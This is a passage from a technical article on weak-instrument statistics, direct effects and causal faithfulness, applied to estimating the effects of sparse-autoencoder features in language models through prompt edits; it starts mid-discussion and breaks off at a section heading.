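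The *conditional likelihood-ratio* (CLR) test compares the fit at b with the best fit at any value:

LR(b) = K·[AR(b) − min AR]

The CLR test's critical value depends on how strong the instruments are in the sample. It approaches 3.84 with strong instruments and the AR test's critical value with very weak ones. *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models* (Bi, Kang and Taylor, 2020) cites earlier work showing that the CLR test has nearly the highest possible power within a broad class of tests. With one instrument and one feature, all three tests are the same.

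Londschien compares the methods by estimating the effect of a year of schooling on log wages. The data, from the economist David Card, cover 3,010 American men, and the five instruments include living near a college. The usual interval is 0.058 to 0.232, the AR set is 0.083 to 0.352, and the CLR set is 0.073 to 0.396. The LM set has two pieces, −0.594 to −0.059 and 0.061 to 0.467.

The AR set is the narrowest of the three robust sets partly because the instruments give slightly different estimates of the effect. These differences raise the AR statistic at every b, so the test rejects more values. If the estimates differ enough, the test rejects every value and the set is empty. A narrow AR set can therefore be a sign of invalid instruments rather than a precise estimate.

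### Estimators with less bias

A researcher usually wants a point estimate as well as a set. Two-stage least squares chooses the b that minimises (Y − bA)ᵀP(Y − bA). Even at the true effect, chance associations with K instruments make this quantity about K times the variance of Y − bA. Because that variance is smaller near the OLS slope, the minimum moves towards OLS. With the twenty edits, the expected value is

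20(β − b)² + 20[1 + 1.6(β − b) + (β − b)²]

The minimum is at b = 0.9, which matches the bias found in the previous section.

The limited information maximum likelihood (LIML) estimator minimises the AR statistic instead. Dividing by the residual variance makes the chance part about 20 at every b, so the approximate expected value is again smallest at b = 0.5. With one instrument per feature, LIML equals two-stage least squares and so offers no improvement. Like the one-instrument estimator, LIML has no mean. Fuller's version adjusts it slightly towards OLS, which gives it one.

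Jackknife estimators deal with the chance fits directly. They predict each prompt's A from the other prompts, so its own V plays no part in the prediction. A simple version leaves out the diagonal terms of P:

β̂ = Σ_{i≠j} P_ij A_i Y_j / Σ_{i≠j} P_ij A_i A_j

In the example, the diagonal terms contribute 16 to the numerator of the error and 20 to its denominator. Without them, the approximate bias falls from 16/40 to 0/20.

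### Thousands of weak instruments

An interpretability researcher could randomise thousands of token substitutions, each of which slightly changes a feature. *Weak Identification with Many Instruments* (Mikusheva and Sun, 2023) surveys methods for this situation. Two-stage least squares converges to the true effect only if the concentration parameter μ² grows faster than the number of instruments, K. Jackknife estimators only need μ² to grow faster than √K.

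Suppose 1,000 substitutions each contribute 0.5 to μ². The expected F is only 1.5, and two-stage least squares keeps two thirds of the OLS bias, so its estimates are near 1.03. For a jackknife estimator, the relevant measure of instrument strength is about μ²/√(2K) when the errors have equal variances. Here it is 11. Mikusheva and Sun estimate this measure with a statistic called F̃ and consider the jackknife t-test reliable when F̃ exceeds 4.14. The test still requires a special standard error, because the usual formula understates the uncertainty.

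Their reanalysis of the quarter-of-birth study shows how misleading the ordinary F can be in this setting.

| Result | 180 instruments | 1,530 instruments |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage F | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| F̃ | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Jackknife estimate | 0.099 | 0.072 |
| Jackknife interval | 0.066 to 0.132 | 0.024 to 0.121 |
| Jackknife AR set | 0.008 to 0.201 | −0.047 to 0.202 |
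| Jackknife LM set | 0.067 to 0.135 | 0.022 to 0.127 |

The extra 1,350 instruments made every interval wider. Each new instrument adds another first-stage slope to estimate, and the added noise can outweigh the added information. Mikusheva and Sun proved in 2022 that the √K requirement is unavoidable if the researcher knows nothing about the slopes. A researcher who can predict which substitutions raise formal tone can replace the many instruments with a single count of those substitutions.

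The ordinary AR test also becomes unreliable when the number of instruments is a sizeable fraction of the number of prompts. The jackknife versions in the table leave out the diagonal terms and use critical values from the normal distribution. Mikusheva and Sun recommend the jackknife LM test by default because it matches the jackknife t-test when instruments are strong and stays valid when they are weak. In their simulations with 200 observations and 40 weak instruments, however, the jackknife AR test rejected false values more often.

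### Several features at once

If "do not" raises both formal tone and deference, a researcher could treat both features as causes:

Y = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + ε

Estimating the separate effects of several features requires at least as many instruments as features, and the instruments must move the features in different proportions. If one edit raises tone by 0.04 and deference by 0.02, and another raises them by 0.08 and 0.04, the two edits can identify only 2β₁ + β₂, where β₁ is the effect of tone and β₂ is the effect of deference. The *rank condition* rules this out by requiring the matrix of first-stage slopes to have as many independent columns as there are features.

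Separate F-statistics can be large even when this condition nearly fails. Suppose one edit has slopes of 0.02 on both tone and deference, while another has slopes of 0.02 on tone and 0.018 on deference. Suppose also that the remaining variation in the two features is uncorrelated and has variance 1 for each. With 100,000 prompts, the expected F is about 41 for tone and 37 for deference. But the edits barely change the difference between the features, and the weakest combination of the features has a concentration parameter of about 0.1.

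The Cragg–Donald statistic measures the strength of that weakest combination. If A is now the matrix with one column per feature, it is

CD = (n − K)·λ_min([Aᵀ(I − P)A]⁻¹AᵀPA)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. With one feature, it equals K times the first-stage F.

To test β₁ alone, the researcher fixes a value for it and chooses the β₂ that minimises the AR statistic. The critical value has one fewer degree of freedom for each coefficient chosen this way. Londschien explains that the resulting confidence sets are bounded for every coefficient or for none. They are bounded only if the Cragg–Donald test rejects a failure of the rank condition at the same level. The AR version has been proved valid in general, while the LM version needs an additional technical condition and the CLR version for single coefficients rests on a conjecture.

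A full activation has thousands of coordinates, usually far more than there are instruments. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) warns against compressing a high-dimensional treatment without considering the instruments, because an instrument may then affect the outcome through a discarded direction, which violates the exclusion restriction. The same could happen when a few SAE features replace the full activation.

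One linear method regresses every coordinate of the treatment on the instruments, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the instruments move the treatment. It then runs the instrumental-variable regression on the treatment's components along those directions. In a synthetic example, the resulting interventions improved the outcome, while interventions based on principal components made it worse.

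With a single prompt edit, the method would use the direction of the edit's average shift, δ, which makes the remainder r in the earlier formula zero. If the network is linear and the activation is complete, exclusion then holds by construction. However, the estimate is the effect of steering along δ, which may mix tone, deference and length.

Learning the direction is also hard when the edit is weak. With 10,000 prompts and 3,584 independent coordinates of variance 1, the noise in the estimated shift has a length of about 0.6, which is thirty times the edit's 0.02 effect on formal tone. The researcher would need many more prompts or minimal pairs, and should use different prompts to learn the direction and to estimate its effect.

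### Controls learned by machine

Controlling for measurements of the unedited prompt can make an instrument stronger. If they predict 90 per cent of the variance of V, removing the predictable part raises μ² from 4 to 40 with the same 10,000 prompts. The controls must be measured before the edit, because adjusting for a feature that the edit changes can make Z related to the confounders.

Meng (2026), in *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, adjusts for controls with flexible machine-learning models. The method predicts the outcome, the treatment and the instrument from the controls, then applies the AR test to the residuals. It uses cross-fitting, so the models that make predictions for one part of the data train only on the other parts. Meng proves that the test remains valid with weak instruments and clustered data if the prediction errors shrink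 fast enough.

In the main simulations, 95 per cent AR sets contained the true value 93.8 to 96.8 per cent of the time. Coverage fell to 92.0 per cent in deliberately difficult cases. Ignoring clusters reduced coverage to 51 per cent in one design and 69 per cent in another.

The diagnostics can also show why an instrument has become weaker. In data on bail decisions, a random forest fitted the instrument well on its training data but had no predictive value on new data. Subtracting its predictions added noise, and F was 14.2, against 20.1 with a simpler model. The AR set widened from [−1.02, −0.04] to [−1.12, 0.10], which includes zero.

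In data on distance to college, the instrument seemed predictable, with an R² of 0.78, only because observations from the same area appeared in both the training and test data. Keeping all observations from an area in one set or the other reduced the R² to −0.07. Prompts from the same template could cause the same leakage if they are split between training and test data.

If a fair coin sets the edit, the researcher already knows the instrument's expected value and doesn't need to learn it. The same is true of a sampled token with a known probability. In both cases, learned controls are useful mainly for predicting A and Y.

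Using many controls as well as many instruments creates another problem, because adjusting for the controls makes the prompts' residuals depend on one another. In Mikusheva and Sun's simulation with 1,669 observations, 48 instruments and 119 controls, two simple jackknife AR tests rejected a true value 11 and 1.3 per cent of the time, while a corrected version rejected it 5 per cent of the time. Meng's results cover only a fixed number of instruments. Meng also describes newer tests by Navjeevan (2026) and by Lim, Wang and Zhang (2024) that allow any number of instruments but adjust for controls by ordinary linear regression.

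### Why selecting strong instruments causes bias

Even the AR test loses its guaranteed error rate if researchers report it only when the instrument looks strong, because confounding links the chance errors in the test to those in F. Among samples of the running example with an F above 10, the usual interval excludes the true effect about 43 per cent of the time. The AR set excludes it in about 17 per cent of those samples, compared with 5 per cent of all samples.

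Bi, Kang and Taylor found similar failures in simulations with 1,000 observations and ten instruments. In extreme cases, the usual interval covered the true effect only 20 per cent of the time. They propose correcting the test by calculating how it behaves among samples that pass the screen. In Card's data, with one instrument and an F of 13.3, the correction widens the interval for the effect of schooling from [0.024, 0.239] to [−0.094, 0.357].

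This does not show that schooling has no effect. The correction conditions on more than F exceeding 10, so some of the lost precision comes from the method itself. The correction is also unnecessary if the researcher would have reported an AR set whatever F was. For the same men and instrument, Meng reports AR sets that exclude zero, such as 0.03 to 0.27.

A screen does less harm if the researcher commits to reporting a robust confidence set when the instrument fails it. Mikusheva and Sun calculate that, with many instruments, a nominal 5 per cent test then has an overall error rate of at most 7 per cent. Splitting the prompts, as suggested in the previous section, is simpler. Bi and colleagues object that splitting wastes data. That matters for a survey of 3,010 men, but much less for a model that can process new prompts with little compute.

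### A procedure for interpretability researchers

1. Use a pilot set of prompts to choose the feature direction, the edits and the number of prompts for the main study. Do not reuse the pilot prompts in the main analysis.
2. Randomise the edits, or run minimal pairs if possible. Record which prompts share a coin flip, and treat them as a cluster.
3. Report F, but publish the result whatever its value. Stopping as soon as the confidence set becomes finite is another way of selecting on strength.
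4. With one edit, report the AR set even if it is unbounded. With minimal pairs, test whether the average of ΔY − bΔA is zero, where Δ is the difference within a pair.
5. With a few edits, report the CLR set and the LIML estimate. Londschien's Python package, ivmodels, calculates both. With hundreds or thousands of edits, use the jackknife LM set and a jackknife estimate, or combine the edits into one instrument if their directions are predictable.
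6. With several features, report the Cragg–Donald statistic and an AR set for each coefficient.
7. State the case for the exclusion restriction separately, because none of these methods protects against an edit that affects the output by another route.

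## What if the instrument also affects the output by another route?

The weak-instrument methods all assume that the prompt edit affects the reply only through formal tone. But "do not" might also make the reply slightly more polite for another reason, such as the model's tendency to copy the style of its instructions. An effect that bypasses the feature, called a direct effect, biases the estimate, and the bias is larger when the instrument is weaker.

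### How a weak instrument magnifies a small direct effect

Add a term for the direct effect to the equation for the output:

A = πZ + V
Y = βA + δZ + ε

Here δ is a single number, the amount by which one unit of Z changes Y without going through A. (An earlier formula used the same symbol for the edit's whole shift of the activation.) Since Z has variance 1, the covariances become

cov(Z,A) = π
cov(Z,Y) = βπ + δ

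and the instrumental-variable estimate tends to

cov(Z,Y)/cov(Z,A) = β + δ/π

In the running example, β is 0.5 and π is 0.02. If δ is 0.01, the estimate tends to 0.5 + 0.01/0.02 = 1.0, twice the true effect. Yet through the direct route alone, switching from "don't" to "do not" would raise the chance of a polite reply only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. If π were 0.5, the same δ would add only 0.02 to the estimate.

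The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so a weak instrument is a problem even with unlimited data. Extra prompts make the result more misleading because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, calls an estimator in this position "confidently wrong". With 10,000 prompts, the usual 95 per cent interval around an estimate of 1.0 runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, which includes the true effect. With a million prompts, it runs from 0.93 to 1.07, which excludes it. The Anderson–Rubin test has the same problem, rejecting the true effect in about 17 per cent of samples of 10,000 prompts and in practically every sample of a million.

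A high first-stage F-statistic does not rule out a large bias from a direct effect. In simulations with a direct effect of 0.05 and a true effect of zero, Ghose Chowdhury held the target F at 100 while increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000. Keeping F constant in a larger sample requires a weaker instrument, and the bias rose from 0.05 to 0.40. The bias depends on the size of the first-stage slope relative to the direct effect, which F does not measure because it compares the slope with its sampling error.

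Once δ exceeds 0.016 in the running example, the instrumental-variable estimate is further from the truth than the ordinary regression slope of 1.30. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which replicates more than sixty studies, describes this as the likely outcome when instruments are invalid. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) shows that a weak instrument also magnifies the bias from any link between the instrument and the confounders, such as one left by imperfect randomisation.

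Restricting the analysis to cases that respond strongly to the instrument can reduce the bias from a direct effect. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) describes a simulation in which only 15 per cent of units respond to the instrument and the other 85 per cent receive a direct effect of 0.20. The estimator attributes the whole direct effect to the few units that respond, which implies a bias of about 0.85 × 0.20/0.15 = 1.1. The bias fell when the researchers could predict which units would respond and gave less weight to groups with few responders.

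In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, the edit raised formal tone by 0.06 in business letters and by 0.02 in messages to friends. If it also raised Y directly by 0.02 in both, the estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.53 for letters and from 1.4 to 2.4 for messages. Using letters alone would reduce the bias, but the result would apply only to letters.

### Where the direct effect comes from in a network

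For a feature in the residual stream, δ has a geometric meaning. As before, split the shift that one unit of Z causes into πd, the part along the feature's direction, and a perpendicular remainder r. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the residual stream. The formula derived earlier for a linear network then gives the instrumental-variable estimate as

g·d + (g·r)/π

The first term is the effect of steering along d, which is β, and the direct effect δ is g·r. The formula holds approximately in a nonlinear network if the edit is small. When the gradient and the shift vary between prompts, the bias is the average of g·r divided by the average of π, plus any difference from weighting the prompts unequally.

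The remainder r contains every other feature that the edit changes, as well as the shifts at every other token position. Its length relative to π depends on how closely the edit's shift lines up with d. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, r is about half as long as the part along d, and at 0.02 it is fifty times as long.

Low similarities are likely because features overlap. At most 3,584 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, but the SAEs that Kialy and colleagues used have 131,072 features. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about ±1/√3584 ≈ ±0.017. An edit that strongly changes one feature will therefore slightly change the measured values of many unrelated ones.

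Suppose that one unit of Z shifts only a contraction feature, by one unit along its direction c, and that c has a similarity of 0.02 with d, the direction for formal tone. The first-stage slope is then 0.02, as in the running example, but nearly all of the shift is remainder. Suppose also that steering by one unit along c raises Y by 0.02, compared with 0.5 for formal tone. The estimate is 0.02/0.02 = 1.0, twice the effect of formal tone. Half of the change in Y comes from the part of the shift along d (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01), and the other half is the direct effect.

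A weak first stage may therefore mean that the edit mostly does something else. It may also mean that the edit is small but well aimed, with a short remainder, and we can't tell which from the slope alone. A stronger instrument, which an economist worried about a direct effect might look for, helps in a network only if the edit is better aimed. For example, writing "do not" in five places might multiply both π and r by five, which would make F about 25 times as large and leave (g·r)/π unchanged.

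A researcher who wants to check that g·r is zero needs the gradient, and the same gradient gives g·d, the effect the instrument was meant to estimate. Adding r to the activation during a run would also test the instrument, but anyone who can do that can also steer along d and measure its effect directly. Researchers with full access to the model can therefore verify the instrument, but they don't need it. Researchers without that access have to rely on assumptions about the direct effect.

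### Putting limits on the direct effect

*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) relaxes the assumption that δ is exactly zero. The researcher instead specifies a range or a probability distribution for δ. With a range, the simplest method is to subtract δZ from Y for each value of δ in the range, calculate a confidence interval each time, and report the union of the intervals.

Suppose a researcher has unlimited prompts and an estimate of 1.0 with a first-stage slope of 0.02. If δ lies between −0.01 and 0.01, then β lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If δ lies between −0.02 and 0.02, then β lies between 0 and 2, and the researcher can no longer conclude that formal tone has any effect. With a slope of 0.5, even the wider range for δ would keep β within 0.04 of the estimate.

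The method also works with the Anderson–Rubin test. The researcher rejects a proposed effect b only if the slope of Y − bA on Z is incompatible with every δ in the range. If the true δ is in the range, the test rejects the true effect at most 5 per cent of the time, however weak the instrument is.

Someone who cannot defend a range for δ can instead report how large δ would have to be to change the conclusion. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) takes this approach for binary outcomes, such as whether a reply is polite. In the linear model with one instrument, the estimated effect reaches zero when δ equals the reduced-form slope, here 0.02. The reader can then judge whether another route could plausibly explain the whole association between the edit and the reply.

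Data can sometimes suggest a range for the direct effect. In *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) estimate this effect in a group where the instrument does not affect the treatment, then use the estimate in the method of Conley and colleagues. Geneticists use similar groups as a check. In *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization*, Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024) give the example of genetic variants that affect how the body processes alcohol. Women in East Asia drink much less than men, so if the variants also predicted disease in women, they would probably affect it by a route other than drinking.

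Minimal pairs make such groups easy to find. A researcher can select prompts in which "do not" leaves formal tone unchanged and see whether the reply changes anyway. But this gives the right δ only if the direct effect is the same in prompts where "do not" does change formal tone.

Glymour, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Robins (2012), in *Credible Mendelian Randomization Studies*, explain that this assumption can fail when the instrument first affects an intermediate variable that drives both the treatment and the other route. In a network, an early feature for contractions might drive both formal tone and casual punctuation. If that early feature doesn't respond to contractions inside quotations, neither later feature will respond there, and the check will show no direct effect. Shared early features are common in networks, so prompt edits probably often violate this assumption.

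The researcher could also get a rougher range for δ by making many paraphrases that leave formal tone unchanged, measuring the average effect of each on Y, and using the spread of these averages. This assumes only that the side effects of "do not" are similar in size to those of other paraphrases, which is the most plausible of the assumptions these defences make. But the range may be too wide to be useful, given how often paraphrases changed the model's answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

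### Comparing an estimate with the ordinary regression

If confounding makes the ordinary regression slope too high, a valid instrument should give a lower estimate. Glymour and colleagues apply this check to a study that used a variant of the FTO gene as an instrument for the effect of obesity on mental disorder. Confounding probably makes that association too strong, but the instrumental-variable estimate was 0.907, compared with 0.064 from ordinary regression. The original researchers concluded that the variant was probably not a valid instrument. It had passed the check described above, because among women in the study it predicted neither body mass index nor mental disorder.

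The comparison is easy to pass for features in a network. In the running example, the biased estimate of 1.0 passes because it is below the regression slope of 1.30. Guo and colleagues found that regression slopes were typically more than twenty times a feature's actual effect, so an estimate could be ten times the actual effect and still pass.

### Comparing several edits

An overidentification test, which requires more instruments than features, checks whether the instruments give the same estimate of the feature's effect. The usual version, the Sargan or J-test, uses the two-stage least squares estimate β̂ and tests whether the instruments still predict the residual Y − β̂A. This test is unreliable with weak instruments, but Londschien describes a version that uses the minimum of the Anderson–Rubin statistic and remains valid.

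The test can have little power even when one of the instruments is valid. Suppose that two edits each have a first-stage slope of 0.02, and only one has a direct effect on the output, of 0.01. The estimate from that edit tends to 1.0, and the estimate from the other tends to 0.5. With 10,000 prompts, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference in only about one sample in eight. With 100,000 prompts, it would do so about three quarters of the time.

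If all the instruments share a bias, collecting more data won't reveal it. Glymour and colleagues warn that several variants of one gene may affect the outcome through the same unwanted pathway. Similarly, replacing "don't" with "do not" and "can't" with "cannot" could shift the same contraction feature. If the two edits shift the activation by different amounts in the same direction, π and r change in proportion, and both estimates tend to the same wrong number.

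The test can also reject valid instruments. If one edit changes formal tone mostly in letters and another mostly in messages, the two edits may give different estimates because formal tone has a different effect in those prompts. The same problem arises when a feature combines several properties and different edits change different ones.

### Methods from genetics

Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments, often faces this problem because many genes affect several traits. Geneticists call this pleiotropy. A variant can still be valid if the other traits it affects all lie on its path through the treatment to the outcome. Burgess and colleagues call this vertical pleiotropy, and use "horizontal pleiotropy" for cases where the variant has another route to the outcome. Similarly, an edit that changes a contraction feature, which then changes formal tone, is harmless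 if the contraction feature has no other effect on the reply.

With several instruments, the estimate from instrument j tends to β + δ_j/π_j. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, noticed that these estimates resemble the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis. Their method, MR-Egger, adapts a test for publication bias. It starts from the reduced-form slopes:

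τ_j = βπ_j + δ_j

The researcher codes every instrument so that π_j is positive, then fits a line to the points (π_j, τ_j). Two-stage least squares is equivalent, in large samples, to forcing the line through the origin. MR-Egger adds an intercept, which estimates the average direct effect, while the slope estimates β. MR-Egger can work even if every instrument is invalid, as long as the direct effects are unrelated to the first-stage slopes. This condition is called InSIDE, for "instrument strength independent of direct effect".

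The weighted median, which Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, instead requires some instruments to be valid. In its simplest form, it sorts the separate estimates, gives more weight to the more precise ones, and takes the estimate at which the cumulative weight passes one half. It converges to the true effect if valid instruments carry more than half the weight, whatever is wrong with the others. A related method groups similar estimates and uses the largest group. *Causal inference in health and disease* explains that this works if the instruments in that group are valid, even if they are a minority overall.

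To compare the methods, suppose that five edits have first-stage slopes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, that the true effect is 0.5, and that the number of prompts is unlimited.

| Direct effects | Two-stage least squares | Weighted median | MR-Egger | Do the edits disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for the second and fourth edits, zero for the rest | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.01 for every edit | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Yes |
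| Half of each edit's first-stage slope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

In the last row, all the methods give the same estimate, which is twice the true effect. The MR-Egger intercept is zero, and an overidentification test detects no problem.

The methods worked well in research on cholesterol. Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol have not prevented heart disease in trials, and many genetic variants that affect HDL also affect other blood fats. In the 2016 analysis by Bowden and colleagues, the standard method's estimate of −0.25 on the log-odds scale suggested that HDL was protective. The weighted median gave −0.07 and MR-Egger −0.01, neither significantly different from zero. All three methods detected the well-established harm from LDL cholesterol.

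A result near zero from MR-Egger can also reflect its low precision. For systolic blood pressure and heart disease, the method reduced the estimate from 0.054 to 0.015, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Yet randomised trials show that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease. Bowden and colleagues point out that MR-Egger's wide confidence interval was consistent with those trials.

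### Could prompt edits meet these assumptions?

InSIDE is doubtful for prompt edits. Bowden and colleagues note that it fails when the direct effects run through a confounder of the treatment and the outcome. An edit that makes a prompt resemble a business letter would affect the output through the business correspondence feature, which is one of the confounders in the running example. The edits that raise formal tone most would then tend to have the largest direct effects, as in the last row of the table.

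The 2016 simulations by Bowden and colleagues included this kind of failure. The true effect was zero, there were 10,000 participants, and each variant had a 10 per cent chance of being invalid. The average estimate was 0.18 for the standard method, 0.15 for the weighted median and 0.36 for MR-Egger. In the 2015 simulations, MR-Egger was less biased than the standard method when InSIDE failed, so its performance depends on how InSIDE fails.

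Weak edits create further difficulties for MR-Egger:

- Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, explain that the method treats the estimated first-stage slopes as known. Sampling errors in these slopes flatten the fitted line.
- If the edits all have similar effects on the feature, the points lie close together horizontally and the line's slope is very imprecise.
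- The results depend on how the researcher codes each instrument, as Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) discuss in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*. A very weak edit may appear to lower formal tone by chance, and would then enter the analysis with the wrong sign.
- Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, advises against using the method when both sets of slopes come from the same subjects. An interpretability researcher can avoid this by estimating the first stage on one set of prompts and the reduced form on another.

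The weighted median is less sensitive to weak instruments, but its main assumption seems even harder to meet. An edit has no direct effect only if g·r is zero. Since r has thousands of coordinates and the network uses many of them, there is little reason to expect this of even one edit, let alone most. In genetics, *Using Mendelian randomization to determine causal effects of maternal pregnancy (intrauterine) exposures* warns that all the variants are likely to be invalid when a study relates a trait in the mother to the same trait in her child. The child inherits some of the mother's variants, which can affect the child's trait directly. Similarly, a prompt edit stays in the text, where every later layer can respond to it.

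The median could still be approximately right if the direct effects were small compared with the first-stage slopes, or if about half of them raised the estimate and half lowered it. The direct effects of edits to unrelated parts of a prompt, such as the greeting, the vocabulary and the date format, might roughly balance in this way. But edits that make a text more formal also tend to make it longer and more deferential, so their direct effects may mostly push the estimate in one direction. The method based on the largest group could fail if several edits work through one contraction feature, because they would give similar wrong estimates and could form the largest group.

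Some features may have no suitable instrument. Burgess and colleagues give the example of eating with chopsticks. Genetic variants may predict it in a Western population, but probably because they reflect ancestry or social background, which affect health in many other ways. A feature that depends on the overall meaning of a prompt may also lack a suitable instrument, since any edit that changes the feature would change much else. A feature for British spelling is a better candidate, because a researcher can change a word's spelling without changing its meaning.

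Interpretability researchers have one advantage over geneticists, who cannot measure every trait that a variant affects. Recorded activations show the whole shift πd + r for each edit, apart from sampling error, though not its effect on the output. A researcher can therefore check whether two edits shift the activation in nearly the same direction. If they do, similar estimates from the two edits are not evidence that the edits are valid.

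Measured shifts could also help remove the bias. Suppose two edits have the same remainder r and the same direct effect, 0.01, but first-stage slopes of 0.03 and 0.01. If the true effect is 0.5, their reduced-form slopes are 0.025 and 0.015. Taken separately, the edits give estimates of 0.83 and 1.5, but dividing the difference in reduced-form slopes by the difference in first-stage slopes gives 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, the true effect. This needs no gradient and no assumption like InSIDE. Real remainders will rarely match exactly, and a few dozen edits cannot cancel thousands of coordinates, but a weighted combination might shorten r considerably relative to π. This is only a proposal, and it would require precise estimates of the shifts, preferably from minimal pairs.

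## How are weak instruments related to near-violations of causal faithfulness?

A direct effect can hide a feature's effect as well as exaggerate it. If "do not" makes a polite reply more likely through formal tone and less likely by another route, the two effects may cancel, leaving no association between the edit and the reply. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that such cancellations never happen. Exact cancellation may be rare, but near-cancellation is hard to distinguish from it in a finite sample. Weak instruments cause a closely related problem.

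### A large effect with no correlation

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example in which X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year and Y is a later measure of disease. Let U stand for all the common causes of the two:

X = aU + e₁
Y = bX + cU + e₂

With every variable scaled to have variance 1, the correlation between smoking (X) and disease (Y) is b + ac. Suppose a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72. Smoking then has a large effect on disease, but ac = −0.72 cancels it, so the correlation is zero. A researcher who cannot observe U and assumes causal faithfulness would conclude that smoking has no effect.

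The usual defence of the assumption is that such coincidences have probability zero, because the combinations with b = −ac form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values, and a surface has no volume. Researchers often rely on the assumption without saying so. Robins and colleagues give the example of the common practice of dropping a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small.

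### Why no sample size is large enough

Near-cancellations, unlike exact ones, take up volume in the parameter space. If c were −0.79 instead of −0.8, the correlation would be 0.009, and a researcher would need about 97,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With c = −0.799, the number rises to almost 10 million. The effect of smoking is 0.72 in both cases.

Robins and colleagues describe this problem using two definitions of consistency for tests that can accept the hypothesis of no effect, reject it or return "no conclusion". A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for each possible state of the world, its chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed to make that chance small may depend on the state of the world, which the researcher doesn't know. A test is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size keeps the chance of error low in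 every possible state, except those where the effect is smaller than some chosen minimum.

Their main theorem concerns the case where the researcher knows the time order of the variables but cannot observe U. Under causal faithfulness, pointwise consistent tests exist. One such test returns "no effect" when X and Y appear independent and "no conclusion" otherwise. But no uniformly consistent test exists, apart from trivial ones that never reach a conclusion. For any sample size, some combination of a, b and c satisfies causal faithfulness, has a large b and makes X and Y almost independent. For the same reason, no valid confidence interval reliably narrows to the true effect.

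Randomising X solves the problem because it removes the arrow from U to X. Measuring U also solves it if U takes only a few values. If U is continuous or has many levels, there is again no uniformly consistent test unless the researcher assumes, for example, that the outcome varies smoothly with U. A network's activations have thousands of continuous coordinates, so recording all of them does not remove the need for such assumptions.

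The theorem's practical importance depends on how likely near-cancellations are. Robins and colleagues describe a Bayesian analysis with a fixed prior probability for every causal graph and a smooth prior over the possible effects. As the sample grows, near-cancellations receive less weight, and if X and Y are independent, the analysis converges on "no effect". It does not converge if the prior probability of no confounding is very small relative to the sample size. This second assumption seems to describe most features in a network better, given how well Guo and colleagues could predict each feature from the others.

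### How common are near-cancellations?

Zhang and Spirtes (2003) restore uniform consistency in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* by assuming that near-cancellations do not occur. Their condition uses partial correlations, which are correlations between two variables after adjusting for others. A normal distribution is *λ-strong-faithful* to a causal graph if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. Under this condition, standard methods for learning a causal graph from data are uniformly consistent for any λ above zero.

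Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, calculated how often this condition fails when the strength of each arrow is a random number between −1 and 1. For a tree, in which only one path joins any two variables, the share of failures among graphs with p variables is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

With ten variables and λ = 0.01, this is about 9 per cent. If the variables form a single loop, the corresponding bound is 37 per cent. If two of the variables are each linked to all eight others, it is over 99.9 per cent, because many paths join the same variables, and their effects can cancel in many ways.

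Uhler and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random graphs for each of several sizes and densities. With ten variables and an average of two links per variable, the condition failed in nearly all graphs at λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent at 0.01 and about 70 per cent at 0.001. Excluding weak arrows made failures much less common for trees but made almost no difference for the graphs with many parallel paths. A language model also has many parallel paths, because its layers share the residual stream.

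These figures overstate the danger for a researcher who wants to know about one effect. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of controls, and the condition fails if even one of the resulting partial correlations is too small. In the smoking example, if a, b and c are random numbers between −1 and 1, b + ac lies within 0.01 of zero only 1 per cent of the time. In about two thirds of those cases, b is larger than 0.1 in absolute value. The risk is greater for a researcher who screens many features, since 1 per cent of the 131,072 features in the SAEs that Kialy and colleagues used is about 1,300.

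Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, propose a weaker condition. It applies only to triangles, meaning sets of three variables in which every pair has an arrow between them. For the two variables at the ends of an arrow with strength e, it requires

|partial correlation| ≥ k·|e|

where k is a small positive constant. The controls must leave both paths open, the arrow itself and the path through the third variable. The condition therefore rules out near-cancellation between the two paths but allows arrows of any strength. In return, their method may miss weak arrows. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their weaker conditions are much more likely to hold in practice.

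### Where weak instruments fit in

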